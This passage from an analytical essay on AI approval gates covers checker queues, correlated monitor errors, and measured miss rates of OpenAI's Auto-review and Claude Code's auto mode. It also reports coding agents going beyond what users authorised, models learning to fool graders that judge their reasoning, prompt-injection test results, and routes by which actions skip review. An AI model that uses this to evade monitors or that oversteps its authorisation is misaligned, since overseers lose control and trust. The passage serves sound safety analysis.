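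Each team had one manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but small for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A team's safety is therefore hard to predict from the model's behaviour alone, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

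Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders at emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it would miss patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix the program. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the results for news articles less clearly.

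The researchers also tried a setup much like an approval gate, in which a programmer could not finish a part until a reviewer approved it. This didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The result is a reason for caution about giving each checker only one part of a recommendation. It applies mainly to checkers that decide how thoroughly to look, since a program that compares a temperature with a limit will do so regardless of how many other checkers there are. All the models came from Anthropic, and the gaps might be smaller on tasks with achievable goals.

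### Letting less through

Choosing models from different companies may do little to stop checkers from making the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

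A more accurate checker can be a better choice than one whose errors overlap less with the other checker's. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful recommendations and the correlation between their misses is 0.36, about 4.2 in every 100 will get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 3.3. Halving each checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.0.

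Giving checkers separate evidence seems to matter more than choosing them from separate model families. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found that a shared source of information predicted which checkers failed together, while a shared model family did not. In the reactor, a second language model that reads the same report adds little, but a flow meter on the suspect valve could reveal the leak. Knight and Leveson made a related suggestion for software, based on how hardware designers work. Rather than rely on chance to make their designs different, hardware designers look for failures that several parts would share and change the design to remove them.

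Google's comparison of the two runs suggests that a checker that reads reasoning should stay useful if its verdicts are kept out of training. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a stage of training that rewards a model only for its actions and ignores its reasoning, because otherwise the model may learn to trick whatever grades the reasoning. He admits that an earlier stage did put some pressure on the reasoning. Rewarding only results doesn't fully solve the problem, because whatever judges the results can also be fooled. GPT-4o was judging only answers when the small model learned to fool it.

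Developers will probably want to train the adviser on some of the checkers' verdicts, since rejections contain useful information about the job. They could still keep all verdicts from at least one checker out of training. If the other checkers start approving more advice and this one doesn't, the adviser has probably learned to get past the other checkers instead of giving better advice. The operators also need to know whether the adviser's supplier trains future versions on its customers' rejected recommendations.

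Operators can estimate how much bad advice gets through by planting harmful recommendations among the real ones and counting how many pass, as long as the gate discards them afterwards. If 20 out of 200 pass, the miss rate is probably between 7 and 15 per cent. Planted cases also show directly how often two checkers miss the same thing. But people can plant only the dangers they have thought of, so the measured miss rate will be lower than the real one. Records of past accidents and near misses would help fill these gaps.

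Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier test, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They give a model a claim and its opposite in separate questions. A checker that accepts both "339 K is safe" and "339 K is not safe" must be wrong about one of them, and if two checkers do this, they share a mistake. In the models' written answers, this test revealed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't reveal the rest, because a checker that wrongly accepts "339 K is safe" and rejects "339 K is not safe" doesn't contradict itself.

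The most effective remedy for diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues tested was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. In the sepsis task, the two measures together raised the teams' safety scores by about 32 percentage points on average, to the level of single agents. The responsible agent alone added about 26 points and the document alone about 15, but neither worked as consistently across models as the combination. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it did little to make them test more.

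The responsible agent could change any part of the program. An approval gate could give one checker a similar role. This checker would see all the evidence and could hold any recommendation, even one that every specialist had approved, but it could not release one that a specialist had rejected.

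## Does checking become the bottleneck?

Checking becomes the bottleneck if an adviser makes recommendations faster than the checkers can judge them. Checking takes time in four ways. Recommendations have to wait for a verdict, and people have to review false alarms. Some subjects have no checker, so someone has to run a real-world test. Engineers also have to build the checkers and keep them up to date.

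### Waiting for a verdict

In the simplest model of a queue, one checker takes recommendations in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and the checker can judge μ an hour on average, though some take longer than others. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from arrival to verdict, in hours, is

1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose the checker can judge 100 recommendations an hour. If 90 arrive each hour, the average wait for a verdict is 6 minutes. If 99 arrive, it is an hour. A 10 per cent increase in recommendations makes the wait ten times as long because a checker with almost no spare time takes much longer to catch up after a busy spell. If 120 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 20 every hour.

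Rejections add to the checker's load if the adviser revises the rejected recommendations and resubmits them. If the checker rejects a share r of everything it sees, and the adviser resubmits every rejected recommendation, the arrival rate rises from λ to λ / (1 − r). With 90 new recommendations an hour and one in ten rejected, the checker receives 100 an hour, which is the most it can handle.

When the checker is a program, more computing power usually removes the bottleneck. If 99 recommendations arrive an hour, raising capacity from 100 to 110 checks an hour cuts the mean time for waiting and checking from an hour to about five and a half minutes. Several checkers can also work on the same recommendation at once, so checking takes only as long as the slowest of them.

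Human reviewers are much harder to add. Of the 100,000 recommendations in the earlier example, a single checker blocked 1,089, and only 90 of those were harmful. If an expert needs ten minutes to review each blocked recommendation, the reviews take about 180 hours, or about two hours for each harmful one blocked.

Blocked recommendations wait in a second queue for expert review. With 90 recommendations an hour, one checker blocks about one an hour, and an expert who can review six an hour settles it in 12 minutes on average, including the wait. If five independent checkers must all approve, they block about 4.5 an hour, and the average rises to 40 minutes. Requiring more approvals can therefore cause long delays even when every checker is fast.

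### OpenAI's Auto-review

Programming already has this problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) observes that AI systems quickly write more code than people can thoroughly review. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer where it can run commands and edit certain files but can't reach the internet. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox, so for those actions it is only an adviser.

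Until April 2026, the user had to give this permission or turn the restrictions off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent decides. This reviewer considers what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. It is meant to stop serious or irreversible harm, such as deleted data or exposed passwords. OpenAI illustrates the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use.

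| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the action | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox setup. In a separate sample of real requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent.

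The snapshot shows how much time the gate saves, but not how many of the 713 approved actions it should have stopped. Real work contains too few dangerous actions to measure this, so the researchers relied largely on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. It also denied 99.3 per cent of actions that resulted from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. That figure covers three serious kinds of attack and falls to 90.2 per cent when deletions and tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were minor. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1 per cent of runs.

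Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to offer certainty. Testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues also say that the system doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the reviewer sees only the requests that reach the boundary.

The reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking, a capable general-purpose model set to reason only briefly. Only its job is narrow, as with the critics in Drexler's open agency. The researchers found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and what users wanted, so the reviewer's narrow job is not a reason to choose a weak model.

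### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has built a similar gate for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions which can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files in the user's project, which the user can review and undo later. A general-purpose model, Sonnet 4.6, judges the rest in two stages. It first gives a yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model runs again on the same information, this time with reasoning.

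| | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions, and the miss rate from 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

At these rates, adding the second stage saves experts' time but lets more harmful recommendations through. Of the 100,000 recommendations above, the first stage alone would pass about 7 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 8,500 sound ones, and an expert would need more than 1,400 hours to review what it blocked. Both stages together would pass 17 harmful recommendations but need only about 80 hours of review. Accepting ten more false approvals to save 1,350 hours of work may be reasonable if the worst outcome is a lost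 afternoon of programming, but it would be a terrible choice for a chemical reactor.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, isn't permission to overwrite its history.

Sonnet checks the agent's commands against the user's messages. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade Sonnet to approve a command. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, Sonnet became worse at judging cases where the agent had gone too far. This is good evidence for withholding the adviser's argument from checkers.

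OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7 per cent of such cases and Anthropic's missed 17 per cent, but OpenAI tested on artificial cases and Anthropic on real ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

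Most of that difference seems to come from the models rather than the gates, since only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### Approval fatigue

Both companies built these gates because of *approval fatigue*. People who receive many permission requests stop reading them and approve by habit. This differs from automation bias, in which people read a recommendation and trust it too much.

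By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97 per cent of its permission requests. We would expect a high rate, since most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them, which suggests that people pay attention when a question seems worth their time.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced one harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

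These results are discouraging for human review, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. The decline over a session is the most useful finding for designing a gate, because it means each unnecessary request makes reviewers less likely to read the next necessary one properly.

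### Tests that take as long as they take

More computing power doesn't help when no program can judge the advice. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science* that AI saved surveyed scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, but that the bottleneck in the scientists' research moved to later stages, such as experiments and validation.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall writes that about 44 per cent of the 637 scientists surveyed reported such a shift. Forty-one per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI had produced. Most of them still saved a lot of time overall. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI.

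Codreanu told Hall that fields differ greatly in this respect. To check what a protein does, for example, someone has to make it and test it in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou added that the experiments laboratories can automate so far are mostly in chemistry, and only some of those, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

Demand for checking also seems to rise with the difficulty of the question. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something, and they did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

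An approval gate has to return "cannot judge" in such cases, but it can still approve a safe test of the advice. If the adviser recommends a new catalyst, perhaps no checker can tell whether it will last a year, but a checker can still judge whether a small trial would be safe. The trial's result can then answer the main question. Trials take time, which is why the untested hypotheses pile up.

### Flaws found faster than people can confirm them

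Computer security shows what happens when searching gets faster but checking doesn't. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for security flaws. Outside security firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw before anyone reports it to the people who maintain the program. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Suspected flaws |
|---|---|
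| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The models were usually right about the flaws that the firms reviewed, but five in six of the flaws the models reported had not been reviewed. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed flaws haven't reached the maintainers because of limited capacity, so flaws wait both before and after review.

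In a harsher review, the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws. But it is hard to dispute that findings are growing much faster than fixes. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the total number of findings rose by 11,813 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

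Anthropic responded by letting maintainers choose to receive reports that nobody has reviewed. Its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced the scanner that produces these reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* calls this an "optional fast track" and acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

Maintainers now have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. This is only one project, but an error rate of 19 in 34 is much higher than the one in twenty that the outside firms found.

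KIberblick's own, much smaller search has produced 120 findings in 15 projects. KIberblick checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a small project can choose easier targets, but it suggests that maintainers act sooner on reports they can rely on, and that a vetting system that passes doubtful cases along to save time may slow down everyone who handles them afterwards.

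### Keeping the checkers up to date

People also have to set up checkers and keep them up to date. Auto mode comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, but each company still has to say which servers, storage and code it trusts. A chemical plant would have to supply far more information and revise it whenever someone replaced a pump or changed a procedure.

Revising a checker can introduce new mistakes. Anthropic gave the safety company Apollo Research two weeks to look for weaknesses in auto mode, then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all these attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

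The change was clearly worth making, but an operator who tested the new version only on the old failures would have seen the gains and none of the losses. Every change to a checker therefore needs a full set of tests. So does every new adviser, because it may make mistakes that the old one didn't. If suppliers release new models every few months, this testing could cost more than running the gate.

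### Would the owners wait?

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that owners would accept such delays for long. Their example is high-frequency trading, in which programs make decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for people to approve each one. A trader who waits for approval loses the deal to one who doesn't. Armies have the same incentive to skip approval, and more to lose if they are slow. Each owner might remove their own gate even if they would prefer that everyone used one.

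Programmers have turned off checks on AI coding tools with much less reason. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules to skip some of them. Some OpenAI staff allowed every command that began with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, so this rule left very little to check.

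Gates that depend on people are the most likely to become a bottleneck. A program can compare an order with a fixed limit fast enough for most trading, but a language model that reads and reasons may take seconds. Owners are also less likely to remove a gate they hardly notice. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the computing that auto mode uses, which removes one reason to switch it off.

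### Checking less

A gate can keep up with a fast adviser if it checks only actions that could do serious damage or can't be undone. OpenAI follows this principle when it uses Codex internally. It wants developers to move quickly on low-risk actions and wants higher-risk actions to be explicit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends sorting actions by both reversibility and impact. For the reactor, that sorting might look like this.

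| Action | Can someone undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the target from 336 to 337 K | Yes | Small | Approve in advance, within limits |
| Reduce the cooling for ten minutes | Yes, if someone notices in time | Large | Automatic checkers |
| Discard a batch of product | No | Moderate | Automatic checkers |
| Release the reactor's contents | No | Large | Automatic checkers and a person |

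Reviewing only the actions that need it can greatly reduce a checker's workload. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2 per cent of actions needed review, so a checker that received 90 requests an hour could serve agents that took 1,250 actions an hour.

Owners who check only some actions can't catch harm in the rest. OpenAI confirms that Auto-review doesn't look at routine actions inside the sandbox. How much this matters depends on which actions skip the check. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode on 128 scenarios with requests of varying vagueness. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the checker, because they belonged to a category that auto mode allows without review.

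The miss rate of 81 per cent is far higher than Anthropic's 17 per cent, but it is probably a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers built the scenarios around ambiguous requests. Even so, a better checker could not have stopped the 51 actions that never reached it. Choosing which actions to check is therefore itself a safety decision, and the adviser shouldn't make it.

Owners can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that first applies rules about what to forbid, then rules about what to allow, and sends the rest to a person. Advance approval takes almost no time per action, but nobody checks the circumstances when the action is taken. A standing approval for temperature targets between 334 and 338 K would let the adviser heat the reactor while a valve was leaking.

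Narrower classes reduce this danger. The approval could apply only while the flow meters give normal readings, and expire at the end of each shift. But every condition adds a rule that someone must maintain, and Huang and Zhou warn that sorting becomes a burden if the classes are too fine. Auto mode takes a simpler precaution and ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs.

Everything that the rules and checkers can't settle goes to a person. At 1,250 actions an hour, the three cases in OpenAI's snapshot would amount to one interruption every two hours and forty minutes, which is few enough for someone to read each case properly. But this delays the hardest cases, and someone has to be available. Claude Code turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and if it is running without a user, it stops. Stopping is safe for most programming, but a reactor that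 has lost its cooling needs a fallback that works until the expert arrives.

These measures work best when people can undo the urgent actions. A trading firm can approve small orders in advance and accept that a few will lose money, because a limit on its total exposure caps the loss. In war, the most urgent action may be to fire a weapon, which nobody can undo. Sorting by risk would send that decision to the slowest check, when the owner has the strongest reason to skip it. A faster checker would weaken that reason, but the reason would remain as long as an enemy might act without a checker.
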